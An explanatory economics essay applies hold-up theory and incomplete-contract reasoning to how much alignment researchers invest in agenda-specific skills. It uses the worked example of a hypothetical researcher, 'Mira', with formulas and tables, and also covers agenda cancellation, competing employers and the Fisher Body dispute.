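# Hold-Up Risk and Researchers' Investment in Agenda-Specific Skills

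## Research agendas, specialized skills and incomplete contracts

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems do what their developers intend. Most alignment researchers work within a research agenda, which is a line of work with its own questions, methods and tools. An organization can start, fund and stop an agenda. In mechanistic interpretability, for example, researchers try to find out which computations take place inside a trained neural network, and they learn special software for recording and altering the network's internal signals. Agent foundations is much closer to pure mathematics. Its researchers use logic, probability and decision theory to ask what it means for a system to have goals or to reason about itself.

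Such fields can take years to learn, and some of what a researcher learns has little use elsewhere. A researcher who expects her organization to drop the agenda, or to bargain hard with her once she has learned it, may therefore learn less of it than would be best for her and the organization together. If many alignment researchers are in that position, their field could have less specialized expertise than it otherwise would, and organizations might increase that expertise by making promises they cannot easily break.

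Hold-up occurs when one party makes an investment and the other then bargains hard to take part of the extra value it creates. Economists developed the idea for power plants and parts suppliers. How it applies to researchers depends on who employs them and who decides what they work on.

Alignment researchers work at AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at nonprofits and universities, or independently on grants. Who can stop an agenda varies among these settings. Executives at a company can move a team to other work or give its computing time to someone else. The director of a nonprofit has the same formal power, but a foundation that supplies most of the budget can also end the agenda by declining to renew its grant. A tenured professor can keep thinking about whatever she likes, but her doctoral students and postdocs usually need the next grant. The person who promises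 a recruit several years on an agenda may therefore lack the power to keep that promise.

### General and firm-specific training

The standard account of who pays for learning at work comes from the economist Gary Becker's *Investment in Human Capital* (1962), which divides training into two kinds. General training raises a worker's productivity in many firms besides the one that provides it. For example, a machinist trained in the army can work for a steel or aircraft firm, and a doctor who interned at one hospital can practice at another. Specific training raises productivity more in the firm that provides it than elsewhere. Completely specific training has no use elsewhere, and Becker thought the training of astronauts, fighter pilots and missile crews came close to this extreme. Much on-the-job training is neither completely general nor completely specific.

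In Becker's benchmark, workers pay for their own general training when employers compete for them. Other firms would bid a trained worker's wage up by the full value of what she has learned, so a firm that paid for the training would get nothing back. She pays by accepting a wage below what she could earn elsewhere while she learns. Actual firms pay more than this benchmark predicts. *The Theory of Human Capital Revisited* (Kessler and Lülfesmann, 2002) cites an estimate that German employers bore a net cost of about 12,300 marks per apprentice in 1985, even though apprentices finish with a certificate that employers across the country accept.

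It is harder to decide who should pay for specific training. If the firm pays for all of it and the worker then quits, the firm loses its investment, because a replacement at the same wage would know less. If the worker pays and the firm then lays her off, she loses hers, because no other employer will pay for what she learned. Becker concluded that each side's willingness to pay depends closely on how likely the worker is to quit or be laid off.

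His solution was to share. A firm can make quitting less attractive by paying trained workers more than they could get elsewhere, which amounts to giving them part of the return. It can then ask them to bear part of the cost. In Becker's notation, let *C* be the full cost of the training, including the output the trainee forgoes while learning, let *MP′* be what she could have produced in that time, and let *a* be the fraction of the return that the firm collects. Her wage during training is then

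*W = MP′ − (1 − a)C*.

She pays the fraction 1 − *a* of the cost and later collects the same fraction of the return. When training is completely general, *a* = 0, so she pays the full cost and collects the full return.

The formula leaves open whether the firm will still honor her fraction once the training is over. Before Becker, Alfred Marshall had described a head clerk whose knowledge was sometimes valuable only to his current employer, and thought that such a clerk's pay was settled by a bargain whose terms were, in theory, arbitrary. Becker replied that Marshall had ignored the effect of wages on turnover, but later economists returned to the idea of a bargain. In Kessler and Lülfesmann's model, the worker and the firm negotiate her second-period wage after the training has ended and its cost is sunk.

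### Task-specific and agenda-specific skill

A researcher's specialized knowledge often belongs to a kind of work more than to a firm, so it fits neither of Becker's categories well. Gibbons and Waldman (2003), in *Enriching a Theory of Wage and Promotion Dynamics Inside Firms*, proposed a third category, task-specific human capital, which is skill that a worker acquires by performing particular tasks and that is of limited use in others. When her employer promotes her to new tasks, she no longer uses some of that skill. In their model, a year in the lower job therefore counts as only a fixed fraction of a year's experience in the higher one. Several firms usually need the same tasks done, so they compete for the skill, and the worker's wage reflects most or all of its value.

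Agenda-specific skill is worth more inside one research agenda than in any other work the researcher could do. The outside share, written λ, is the fraction of the skill's value that remains when the researcher moves to other work. The specific surplus is the rest, the extra value the skill has inside the agenda over its best other use. General skill is worth about as much to many other employers or agendas.

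An organization's ability to exploit the difference depends on the labor market as well as the skill. Becker noted that practically every investment in a worker is specific when her employer faces no competition for her, whereas firms in very competitive labor markets can make few specific investments. Three cases show how this works for researchers.

When only one organization pursues an agenda, a researcher's mastery of the agenda's mathematics is specific to that employer as well as to the agenda. If the organization stops the work, she has nowhere else to do it. If it offers her a poor raise, her alternative is a job that uses only the fraction λ of what she knows.

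Now suppose four organizations pursue the agenda. The researcher's skill is still worth little in other kinds of research, but she can take it to her employer's three rivals. This is the situation Gibbons and Waldman had in mind. Being able to move protects her if her employer bargains hard or loses interest in the agenda. It protects her less if all four organizations depend on one funder, or if a disappointing result leads them all to give up the agenda in the same year.

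Knowledge of one company's internal code, by contrast, is specific to the firm but not to the agenda. Becker counted familiarity with an employer's own organization as specific training, and this includes a researcher's knowledge of the company's training software, its data formats and the colleagues who maintain them. She loses the use of that knowledge when she leaves, but keeps it if the company closes her agenda and moves her to another team. Two researchers with equal seniority can therefore face very different losses from the same decision, depending on whether they spent their time learning the company's systems or building skills specific to the agenda.

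The size of λ for any real agenda is an empirical question, and the general evidence is a reason not to set it near zero. *How general is human capital?*, a study of the tasks people perform in different occupations, found that skills were more portable than earlier research had suggested and that workers tended to move to occupations with similar task requirements. But an occupation is much broader than a research agenda, so portability between occupations is little evidence of how useful a particular proof technique would be outside its agenda.

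### What an employment contract leaves open

The obvious remedy for hold-up is a contract under which the researcher agrees to learn the field thoroughly and the organization agrees to continue the agenda and pay her a fixed share of the proceeds, but such a contract is hard to write. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) observed that actual contracts are ambiguous and leave out important things. An incomplete contract leaves some future events or actions unsettled, and the parties decide or bargain over them later. Hart's central question is who has the right to decide matters the contract doesn't cover. In an ordinary research job, it is mostly the organization, which chooses the projects, the teams and how the computers are used.

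In *Incomplete Contracts*, Tirole (1999) recounts the three reasons economists usually give for gaps in contracts. The parties cannot foresee every event; even if they could, writing them all down would cost too much; and a court can enforce the terms only if it can understand them and check the facts. The last reason depends on whether a fact is verifiable, meaning that someone can prove it to a court or other outside enforcer, which makes it usable as a condition in a contract. This is a stricter standard than being visible, since a supervisor who works beside a researcher every day may know very well how deeply she understands the field but be unable to prove it to a judge.

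A contract can fix a researcher's hours, her salary and the courses she must attend, but not her depth, meaning the amount of agenda-specific skill she acquires. Hart gives a similar example of a power plant that builds next to a coal mine. The two firms can write the location into their contract, just as an employer can require attendance, but perhaps not whether the plant installs a boiler that burns this particular mine's coal efficiently. General skills are easier to contract on because outsiders test them. Kessler and Lülfesmann accordingly allow for contracts on general training, for instance under a formal apprenticeship program, but assume that no contract can fix the amount of specific training. A young research agenda has no examination, and the few people who could set one probably work on the agenda themselves.

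The end of an agenda is hard to specify in a contract for another reason. A contract can guarantee a salary until a given date, since anyone can verify a date and a payment. But the parties want to settle when the organization ought to stop, and that depends on results that nobody has yet. Tirole similarly argues that the parties can hardly describe an invention in advance, because the purpose of the research is to find out what it looks like. A clause obliging the organization to continue "while the work remains promising" would require a court to judge whether unfinished mathematics is promising. An organization can also stop without announcing it, by moving the computing budget and the best engineers elsewhere while the agenda stays on its website for another year.

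Tirole doubted that such gaps do as much damage as economists often assume. People who cannot describe future events may still foresee what those events will be worth to them, and that can be enough. In his example, a researcher who has made an invention describes it to the buyer, who must either accept it at a price fixed beforehand or refuse it and pay nothing, with no further deal allowed. This contract never mentions what the invention is, yet it can give the researcher whatever reward the parties chose at the start. Its weakness is the ban on further deals, because if the buyer refuses a useful invention, both sides gain by agreeing on a new price. Tirole shows that if they would split the gains from a new deal equally, the researcher can never secure more than half of the invention's value. A ban on renegotiation is hard to believe in when the researcher and the organization will continue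 to work together.

Another way to avoid hold-up would be to let only one side make specific investments. *Contracts, Hold-Up, and Labor Markets* (1997) recommends this wherever possible, because employment contracts that lead both sides to invest efficiently are problematic. An organization can make much of the investment itself by buying the equipment, building the software and paying a salary during the months of study, but it cannot do the learning for the researcher.

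### The example of Mira

Mira, a hypothetical researcher, has just joined an alignment team. She has twelve months for learning, which she can divide between the mathematics and tools specific to her agenda and general machine-learning engineering (building and training models), a skill many employers want. Her depth is *x*, the number of months she spends on the agenda, and she spends the other 12 − *x* months on engineering.

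Let one unit of value be what a month of engineering study adds to her worth, at this organization or any other. Let *x* months of studying the agenda be worth 6√*x* units as long as she works on it. The square root reflects diminishing returns. She learns the most in the first month, when she studies the basic definitions and the main software, and less in each later month. She keeps a third of the value of her agenda skills if she moves to other work, so λ = 1/3. The values of the two kinds of skill add together, as in Kessler and Lülfesmann's model.

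| Months on the agenda (*x*) | Value inside the agenda (6√*x*) | Value in other work (one third) | Specific surplus | Value of engineering skill (12 − *x*) | Total if the agenda continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 11 | 17 |
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 20 |
| 9 | 18 | 6 | 12 | 3 | 21 |
| 12 | 20.8 | 6.9 | 13.9 | 0 | 20.8 |

The total is highest at nine months, because the ninth month of agenda study adds about 1.03 units and the tenth about 0.97, while a month of engineering always adds exactly 1. Nine months is therefore best for Mira and the organization together, provided that the agenda is certain to continue and we ignore for now how they divide the money.

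When Mira and the organization bargain, she receives a fraction β of the specific surplus, here one half. The probability that the agenda continues long enough for her to use the skill is *s*, which is 1 when continuation is certain and 1/2 when the organization may stop. All the figures in this example were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for real researchers. The order of events matters more than the figures. Mira chooses *x* first, then the organization decides whether to continue the agenda and, if it does, bargains with her over pay.

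## How hold-up reduces investment in specialized skills

### Where the idea came from

Oliver Williamson came to hold-up by asking why manufacturers make some of their parts and buy others. In *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) recalls the answer he gave in a 1971 article. An ordinary purchase contract usually works if the supplier's equipment would serve any customer equally well. If the equipment is suited to one particular customer, the two firms depend on each other under a contract that is bound to have gaps. When something unexpected happens and the stakes are high, either firm may stop cooperating and press its advantage, so making the part in-house becomes more attractive.

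Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, use the example of a printing press to show how much an owner can lose to hold-up. The owner serves a publisher for $5,500 a day, which just covers $1,500 in operating costs and $4,000 toward the cost of the press. A second publisher would pay at most $3,500. Once the press is installed, the first publisher can push the price down almost to $3,500 before the owner does better by switching customers. The $2,000 difference between the two prices is the press's specific surplus. Owners who expect such a price cut make fewer specific investments, to avoid being "locked in."

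Klein and colleagues expected common ownership to be the usual remedy for hold-up involving machines, with the publisher buying the press. An employer cannot buy a worker to secure their skills, because the law forbids slavery, and so must rely on some kind of contract.

In *Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts*, Grout (1984) modeled the effect on investment for a firm that bargains with a union. Without binding contracts, the firm invests less if the union has any power. It invests as though its equipment cost more than the purchase price, and the difference grows with the union's power. Mira's case reverses the roles, since the worker invests and the employer bargains afterwards.

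Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart studied ownership in 1986. *what is contract theory and why it deserved a Nobel Prize* (2016), an explainer from the University of New South Wales, describes allocating control rights as a powerful way to create incentives when contracts have gaps. But when one party gains those rights, the other loses them and has weaker incentives. Hart and John Moore added renegotiation in 1988. Felli and Roberts (1999) point out in *Competition and Hold-ups* that most of this work concerned two parties bargaining with nobody else competing for either of them. Mira's example also begins with this case because it is the simplest.

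### How much Mira learns

Suppose Mira's agenda is certain to continue, so she has only the later bargain to worry about. The formula for her choice is simpler if diminishing returns to study appear as a rising loss of engineering instead of as square-root values. Let each month of depth be worth *v* = 10 units inside the agenda, and let the outside share λ be 0.3. To learn *x* months of depth, she gives up engineering worth *x*²/2 units. She gives up half a unit for the first month and 9.5 for the tenth, because she starts with the engineering she would have used least and ends with engineering she would have used every week.

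Mira and the organization together gain 10*x* − *x*²/2. Another month is worth learning as long as it adds more than it costs. It always adds 10, and at a depth of *x* the cost is rising at a rate of *x* units per month, so the best depth is

*x* = *v* = 10 months.

The skill is then worth 100 units and has cost 50, for a joint gain of 50.

But Mira and the organization settle her pay only after she has learned. If they fail to agree, she can take her skill elsewhere, where each month of it is worth λ*v* = 3. The remaining 7 units per month are the specific surplus, and her bargaining share β is one half, so she gets another 3.5. Che and Sákovics (2019), in *To trade, or not to trade, that is the question*, use the same division as their benchmark: each side receives what it would have without a deal, plus half of what the deal adds. Mira therefore collects 6.5 units for a month of learning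 that is worth 10. She stops when a further month would cost her more than that:

*x* = *v*[λ + β(1 − λ)] = 10[0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7] = 6.5 months.

Mira stops studying after 6.5 months, three and a half months too early. At that point, more study would add 10 units a month at a cost of 6.5, a net gain of 3.5. That gain falls steadily to zero at ten months, so the total loss is the area of a triangle, 3.5²/2, or about 6.1 of a possible 50 units. Like Grout's firm, Mira acts as though her investment cost more than it does, by about 54 percent in her case.

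If Mira studied for the full ten months, the organization's part of the surplus would rise from 22.75 units to 35, while she would end up about 6.1 units worse off. The organization could pay her 8 units for the extra study, and both would be better off. But it can't write a contract that pays for depth, because depth isn't verifiable. Once she has learned the material, the organization has no reason to pay for what it already has.

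The result depends on her bargaining share:

| Mira's share of the specific surplus (β) | Months she learns | Mira's gain after costs | Organization's gain | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4.5 | 21 | 24.5 |
| 0.25 | 4.75 | 11.3 | 24.9 | 13.8 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 21.1 | 22.8 | 6.1 |
| 0.75 | 8.25 | 34.0 | 14.4 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

With β = 0, she spends three months learning the skill, and only because it has some value elsewhere. *The hold-up problem, innovations, and limited liability* (Schmitz, 2012) describes the extreme case in which an investment has no outside value, so an investor with no bargaining power has no reason to invest.

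An organization that takes the whole specific surplus gets 21 units, less than the roughly 22.8 it would get by taking half, because Mira learns much less. Grout found that unions can likewise become worse off once their power passes a critical level. In Mira's case the organization would do best with β at about 0.29, but it would have to settle on that figure before she starts. Once she has learned, however deep her skills are, a harder bargain always brings it more.

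Giving Mira the whole surplus would restore her full investment in the skill, but the organization would gain nothing from her skill and would have little reason to provide the computers and colleagues she needs.

The square-root version gives a similar result. There λ is one third, so Mira collects two thirds of what her depth is worth and studies the agenda for four months instead of nine. In both versions, the fraction of the joint gain lost is the square of the fraction of value she fails to collect. She misses a third of the value in the square-root version and 35 percent in the other, so the losses are about 11 and 12 percent. If she missed only a tenth, the loss would be 1 percent. Mild hold-up therefore does little damage, and the argument matters mainly where researchers expect to lose a large part of what their skill is worth.

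### What researchers and organizations bargain over

Mira and her employer have to settle more than her pay. If she works on large neural networks, she needs computing time, which the organization allocates month by month. She may need two engineers to build her experiments. She will also want a say in which questions the team takes up next, her name on the results, and permission to publish them. An employment contract usually leaves most of this open, so the organization could pay her what it promised and still take back part of the surplus by assigning her half a week of unrelated product work.

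A lower salary moves money from Mira to the organization without changing what her skill is worth. But if the organization withholds computing time, her skill becomes less productive, so *v* falls and both sides lose. The organization would therefore rather threaten to cut her computing budget than actually cut it.

Publication and credit affect λ. Other employers can judge Mira's ability more easily if they can read her papers and see which parts are hers. If the organization keeps her work secret or credits it to the team as a whole, her outside offers get worse, and the organization can bargain harder over everything else. Secrecy weakens her bargaining position even when the organization has a good reason for it, such as keeping a dangerous technique from spreading.

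### What the argument assumes

The formula assumes that Mira herself bears the loss from studying the agenda, which is the engineering skill she gives up. Her salary doesn't affect her choice because it is the same whether she studies the agenda or engineering. If the organization gave her extra months for agenda study on top of her engineering time, she would give up less engineering skill and learn more about the agenda.

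She also has to expect the bargain before it can reduce her investment. If she arrives straight from a doctorate, trusts the organization and studies for ten months, she collects 65 units instead of 100. She may well think this unfair, but she has not underinvested. The loss of depth comes from people who have been through such a bargain or watched a colleague go through one. It could therefore be larger among experienced researchers changing agendas than among new graduates.

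The argument requires only that Mira's share, β, be less than one. She doesn't need to be a strong negotiator, since a weak one gets a smaller β and learns even less. In *A Theory of the Firm with Non-binding Employment Contracts* (Wolinsky, 2000), individual workers have some bargaining power without a union because their contracts don't bind from one period to the next, but the firm has opportunities to replace them. A researcher in a young agenda is probably hard to replace, which raises her share.

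A researcher can also hold up her organization. Klein and colleagues imagine a peach grower who has already spent $300,000 on a crop worth $400,000 when the pickers' union demands $390,000 to harvest it. A researcher who threatens to quit a month before an important experiment is in the union's position. If the organization expects such threats, it may invest less in her agenda, for instance by not building software that only she can use.

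Caring about what the work achieves can also reduce underinvestment, but enjoying the work does not. If Mira enjoys the mathematics, and the pleasure is worth one unit a month to her, she studies for 7.5 months instead of 6.5. But her pleasure also counts in the joint gain, so the best depth rises to 11 months and the gap is still 3.5 months. The gap narrows if she cares about what her work does for the organization or its mission. If she values each unit the organization receives at half a unit of her own, she studies for 8.25 months, and if she values it as highly as her own, she studies for all ten. Many people go into alignment research because they think the problem is important, which is a serious reason to expect less underinvestment there than in ordinary commercial work. This reason is weaker for a researcher who thinks the problem is important but doubts that her employer will use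 her work well.

In at least one setting, a weak bargaining position leads to too much investment. In Schmitz's model, an inventor does research and then must put in further, unobservable effort to turn the result into a product. He has no wealth, so the customer can't fine him for failing and must offer a bonus large enough to make the effort worthwhile. Products that are harder to develop require larger bonuses. In one of Schmitz's numerical cases, a high-quality innovation adds 3 units to the joint gain but raises the inventor's expected bonus, net of his effort, by about 4.1. The inventor therefore does more research than is best for the two of them together, even when the customer has all the bargaining power. A salaried researcher can't be fined either, so an organization that pays large bonuses for finishing difficult projects might encourage her to choose methods that are harder than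 they need to be. This effect depends on generous rewards for success, so it doesn't apply to a researcher whose pay barely depends on results.

### Fixed salary scales

Some employers publish a salary for each grade and refuse to negotiate. This protects Mira from one kind of hold-up, in which an employer falsely claims that money is short so that it can cut her wage. Klein and colleagues suggested that this risk may be why long-term labor contracts often fix wages but let the firm lay people off. A firm that can save a worker's wage only by losing the worker gains much less from a false claim. However, Mira then risks losing her job instead of having her pay cut.

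A fixed scale also does little to reward depth. If Mira's grade pays the same whether she has studied the agenda for three months or ten, she earns nothing for the extra seven. If she planned to stay and cared only about money, she would study engineering or nothing. The organization no longer bargains over the specific surplus because it already keeps everything above her fixed salary. Promotion for expertise can restore some of the reward, but the organization decides whom to promote. The scale usually doesn't cover computing time, staff or research direction.

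### Competing employers

The protection Mira gets from being able to move to a rival depends on who makes the offers. Felli and Roberts study a market in which workers first acquire skills and then compete for jobs by naming the pay they want. Suppose Mira and one other candidate apply for a post, and the organization would gain 20 units by hiring the other candidate for no pay. Mira can ask for everything she would produce above 20. If she learns more, the organization still gets 20 and she keeps the rest, so she has an incentive to learn the efficient amount. This result holds even with only two workers and one firm.

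When firms bid for workers instead, the winner only has to match the second-highest offer. Suppose a rival organization pursues the same agenda and values each month of Mira's specialized study at 9 units. Her employer then has to pay her 9 per month of study, so she studies for nine months and the joint loss is only half a unit. If the next-best bidder does other work and values a month at 3, she gets 3 per month and studies for three months, just as she would with no bargaining share. Felli and Roberts find that with only one worker and one firm, the worker underinvests unless they receive the entire surplus.

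Research organizations usually make the offers, so the version in which firms bid seems closer to Mira's situation. Competition among them can still work well. Felli and Roberts describe a companion result for markets that match the best workers with the firms that gain most from them. In these markets, the total loss from all workers' underinvestment is smaller than the loss in a single match where the best worker is paid only what the least efficient firm would bid. The second-highest bidder in such a market usually values a worker almost as much as the winner does.

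That protects well against hold-up when several well-funded organizations want the skills, but poorly when only one organization pursues the agenda.

### Learning while the bargaining continues

The formula assumes that Mira finishes learning before she bargains, but real researchers keep learning for as long as they work. Che and Sákovics (2004) show in *A Dynamic Theory of Holdup* that hold-up need not cause underinvestment if the parties are patient enough and can keep investing until they agree on terms.

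In a small example based on their later model, a course of study would cost Mira 6 units and raise the amount she and the organization can divide from 20 to 30. Neither gets anything without a deal. If they bargain once and split the total equally, she gets 10 without studying and 15 − 6 = 9 if she studies, so she doesn't study.

Now suppose that if Mira and the organization fail to agree today, they have an 80 percent chance of being able to try again tomorrow, and both expect her to study tomorrow if she hasn't already. If she turns up untrained today, waiting is worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 units to her and 0.8 × 15 = 12 to the organization. An agreement today produces 20 units, 0.8 more than those two amounts together. They split the extra 0.8 equally, so she gets 7.2 + 0.4 = 7.6. She would get 9 by studying, so this time she studies. The organization has no reason to offer her good terms while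 she is untrained, because it expects her to be trained if they bargain again tomorrow, and so she does better by training today.

Che and Sákovics explain that the remaining question is whether the investor wants to take part at all. For that, her eventual share has to cover the whole cost of learning. In the main example, ten months of study would bring Mira 65 units at a cost of 50, so she would take part. With β = 0, she would receive only 30 and would decline.

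This is probably the most serious theoretical objection to the simple formula, because research jobs last for years and researchers keep learning throughout. But the result depends on what the two sides expect. In the small example, if both believe that Mira will never study, the organization gives her 10 units while she is untrained, and she has no reason to study. The result also depends on negotiations being likely to continue. Che and Sákovics find that the standard predictions still hold when negotiations are very likely to break down after one round. A team whose grant is up for renewal next month, or whose agenda may soon be canceled, is much closer to that case than a permanent institute is.

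### Reputation and the Fisher Body dispute

The most famous example of hold-up comes from the car industry, though economists still disagree about what happened. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy substantially all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years. The long commitment reassured Fisher, which had to build much new capacity to supply one customer. General Motors agreed to pay Fisher's cost, excluding the cost of capital, plus 17.6 percent.

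Demand for closed cars then rose sharply. In the account that Klein and colleagues gave in 1978, General Motors came to think the price far too high, and Fisher refused to put its body plants next to General Motors' assembly plants, where they would have been more efficient. General Motors bought the rest of Fisher in 1926. (It had owned 60 percent since 1919, but the Fisher brothers kept control.)

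Ronald Coase, whose work had inspired this line of research, rejected the story. He pointed out in 2000 that all the body plants Fisher built between 1922 and 1924 were next to General Motors' assembly plants. He also thought that companies seldom exploit their partners, because doing so risks losing future business.

In *Asset specificity and holdups*, Klein accepts the point about the plants but still sees a hold-up. He argues that Fisher threatened not to build next to General Motors, then agreed once General Motors had put up half the additional capital. Because the price formula ignored capital costs, Fisher kept collecting its full margin on plants it had only half paid for. A real delay came later, in 1925 and 1926, when the two companies couldn't agree on a new plant for Buick bodies in Flint and Fisher kept shipping them from Detroit.

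Klein agrees that the fear of losing future business usually keeps partners honest, but he thinks that if conditions change enough, a partner can gain more from driving a hard bargain than its reputation is worth. For example, a research organization may sincerely promise Mira generous terms and then find, after a bad year, that her computing budget would pay for something it now wants more. Reputation should protect her best where the organization hires often and former employees talk freely to applicants.

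Even on Klein's reading, Fisher Body is poor evidence that hold-up makes people invest too little. Fisher took money from General Motors in 1922, but the plants were still built in the right places because both companies could see where a plant was and agree on who would pay for it. Mira's employer can't make a similar agreement about the depth of her skills, because it may never find out that she stopped at six and a half months. By the time they discuss her pay, she has already spent the other months on engineering.

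## How the risk of cancellation differs from hold-up

So far we have assumed that Mira's agenda will continue. But real agendas can be cancelled, and a researcher who expects hers to end will learn fewer skills specific to it, much as she does when she expects a hard bargain. In a hard bargain, the organization takes part of the specific surplus her skills create, whereas after the agenda ends, nobody gets any of it.

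In *The Macroeconomics of Specificity*, Caballero and Hammour (1998) make a similar distinction for whole economies. People are reluctant to make any investment they cannot easily undo, even when contracts work perfectly. Hold-up is an additional problem that arises only when contracts are incomplete.

The complaint that "the agenda might be canceled, so researchers learn too little" can mean three things. Mira may be responding sensibly to a real risk that the research will fail. She may expect to lose out in bargaining if the agenda survives. Or her organization may cancel agendas it should keep. The first case needs no remedy, and a remedy for hard bargaining may not prevent needless cancellations.

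### Mira's choice when the agenda may end

Let *s*, the chance that the agenda continues until Mira can use her skill, be 0.6. As before, a month of depth is worth 10 units inside the agenda and 3 elsewhere. She keeps the 3 units whatever happens. The other 7 exist only if the agenda continues, so on average they are worth 4.2. The best depth for Mira and the organization together is now

*x* = *v*[λ + *s*(1 − λ)] = 10[0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7] = 7.2 months.

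Mira still gets only half of the specific surplus, so she chooses

*x* = *v*[λ + *s*β(1 − λ)] = 10[0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7] = 5.1 months.

Mira studies for 5.1 months, 4.9 fewer than the ten that would be ideal if the agenda were permanent. Only 2.1 of those missing months are underinvestment. The other 2.8 are no loss, because the chance of using them is too low to justify the engineering she would give up. The expected joint gain is 23.7 units at her own choice of 5.1 months and 25.9 at the best choice of 7.2. Persuading her to study for all ten months would lower the gain to 22, leaving the two of them worse off than if nothing were done.

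The size of the gap is *vs*(1 − λ)(1 − β), so it shrinks as cancellation becomes more likely:

| Chance of continuing (*s*) | Best depth for both | Mira's choice | Gap in months | Joint loss from the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 6.1 |
| 0.8 | 8.6 | 5.8 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 0.6 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.4 | 5.8 | 4.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

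Hold-up is a smaller problem in an insecure agenda than in a secure one, because the organization can take half of the specific surplus only if there is a surplus to take. If the agenda is sure to end, Mira studies only what will be useful elsewhere, which is also the best choice for her and the organization together. A promise to continue the agenda that doesn't mention pay therefore has a mixed effect. Raising *s* from 0.6 to 1 would lead Mira to study for 6.5 months instead of 5.1, but the best depth would rise by more, so she would end up further below it.

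A model of a whole economy also shows that a retreat from specialization isn't always a failure. In *Uncertainty and the specificity of human capital*, Gervais, Livshits and Meh (2008) model young workers who choose between general skill and more productive firm-specific skill. Each firm gets a signal of how productive it will be before it hires. When the signals are reliable, firms that expect to do well hire specialists. When they are unreliable, more specialists end up in firms that do worse than expected, and they can't move. Under certain conditions, workers then acquire less specific skill. This isn't a failure in the model, because firms keep their long-term contracts and insurers spread the risk.

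Gervais and colleagues also note that when firms cannot commit to those contracts, hold-up becomes so severe that nobody acquires specific skill. Mira's formula gives the same result when λ and β are both zero.

### When an organization cancels too often

The chance *s* depends partly on the organization, which decides whether to continue. Suppose that it will be in one of three situations when it decides. There is a 20 percent chance that early results have shown the method doesn't work, in which case everyone should stop. There is a 60 percent chance that the agenda is promising and the organization has no better use for its computers and staff. There is a 20 percent chance that the agenda is promising but the same computers and staff could do other work worth 32 units to the organization.

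With 5.1 months of depth, Mira's specific surplus is 35.7 units. That is more than 32, so she and the organization would gain more in total by continuing, even when the other work is available. But the organization cancels in that case because it expects to receive only half of the surplus, about 17.9 units. The chance that it continues is 0.6. If it also counted Mira's loss, the chance would be 0.8, and the best depth would be 8.6 months.

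Of the 4.9 missing months, 1.4 are due to the chance that the research itself fails, which lowers Mira's study time from 10 months to 8.6. Excessive cancellation lowers it by another 1.4, to 7.2, and hold-up by the last 2.1, to 5.1. These amounts depend on the order of subtraction. If the organization canceled only when it should but bargained as before, she would study for 5.8 months, 0.7 more than she does now. If hold-up disappeared but excessive cancellation continued, she would study for 7.2.

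In principle, Mira and the organization could prevent an excessive cancellation by renegotiating. She would normally collect about 33.2 units for her skill: the 15.3 it is worth elsewhere and half of the 35.7-unit specific surplus. If the agenda closes, she gets only the 15.3. The organization needs at least 32 of the 35.7 units to make continuing worthwhile, which leaves 3.7. If they split this equally, Mira gets about 17.2 units and the organization about 33.9, and both do better than under cancellation. In this view of jobs, which economists call Coasean after Ronald Coase, a job ends only when ending it makes the worker and the employer better off in total.

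Such a deal would save the agenda but not remove the hold-up. If Mira expected a deal whenever one was needed, *s* would be 0.8 and she would study for 5.8 months, well short of 8.6.

The assumption that organizations cancel too many agendas may also be wrong. In Caballero and Hammour's model, hold-up discourages people from starting new production units, so too many unproductive old ones keep running. Closures are excessive only relative to the small number of openings. An organization might likewise keep a weak agenda going because people are reluctant to invest in a new one.

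### What stops the parties from saving an agenda

A deal requires Mira to believe that the organization has other work worth 32 units. She can see that her research is going well, so on the figures above there is only a one-in-four chance that such work exists. If she always accepts the reduced pay when the organization claims to have it, the organization can make that claim every time, and she will get about 1.9 units more than she could earn elsewhere. If she always refuses, the organization gives in whenever it is bluffing, so she gets about 17.9 units more than her outside pay three times in four, or 13.4 on average. She does better to refuse, even though the agenda will close in the one case in four when the claim is true. *Layoff Costs and Efficiency with Asymmetric Information* similarly traces excess turnover to wages that the parties settle under asymmetric information.

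Fixed pay can block a deal even when both sides know the facts. In *A Theory of Labor Markets with Inefficient Turnover*, workers quit or employers lay them off when pay differs too much from what a worker produces, because wages adjust slowly and neither side can commit to staying. Mira's deal would cut what she earns from her agenda skill almost in half. An organization with a published salary scale could hardly cut one researcher's pay this way while her colleagues in the same grade kept their full pay.

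In *Marginal Jobs and Job Surplus*, Jäger, Schoefer and Zweimüller (2022) tested whether employers and workers make such deals. In 1988 Austria lengthened unemployment benefits from 30 weeks to 209 for workers aged 50 and over in certain regions, which made leaving a job more attractive. Over the next five years, 51.7 percent of the eligible workers' jobs ended, compared with the 40.8 percent that would have ended anyway. After the government repealed the program in 1993, the remaining jobs ended at the same rate as jobs it had never covered. If people end only the jobs that are worth least to both sides together, the program should have removed the weakest jobs, and those that remained should have ended less often.

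Jäger and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that employers couldn't pay similar workers differently. A job then ends as soon as one side's share is too small, even if the total surplus is still positive. The same thing happens when Mira's organization compares its half of the surplus with 32 units. Jäger and colleagues limit their finding to older, long-serving workers, and the effect came from firms where wages seemed most rigid. A young research team differs from this group in many ways, but it may also have a rigid salary scale.

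Davis and Krolikowski (2025) give more direct evidence in *Sticky Wages on the Layoff Margin*. In late 2018, they surveyed people in Illinois who had recently started collecting unemployment benefits, and concluded that pay cuts acceptable to the workers could have prevented about a quarter of the layoffs. According to the researchers' own summary, *Pay cuts versus layoffs* (Microeconomic Insights), jobs were plentiful at the time, yet 60 percent of permanently laid-off workers said they would have taken a 5 percent cut to stay another year, and a third would have taken 25 percent. Fewer than 3 percent had discussed any cut in pay, benefits or hours with their employer.

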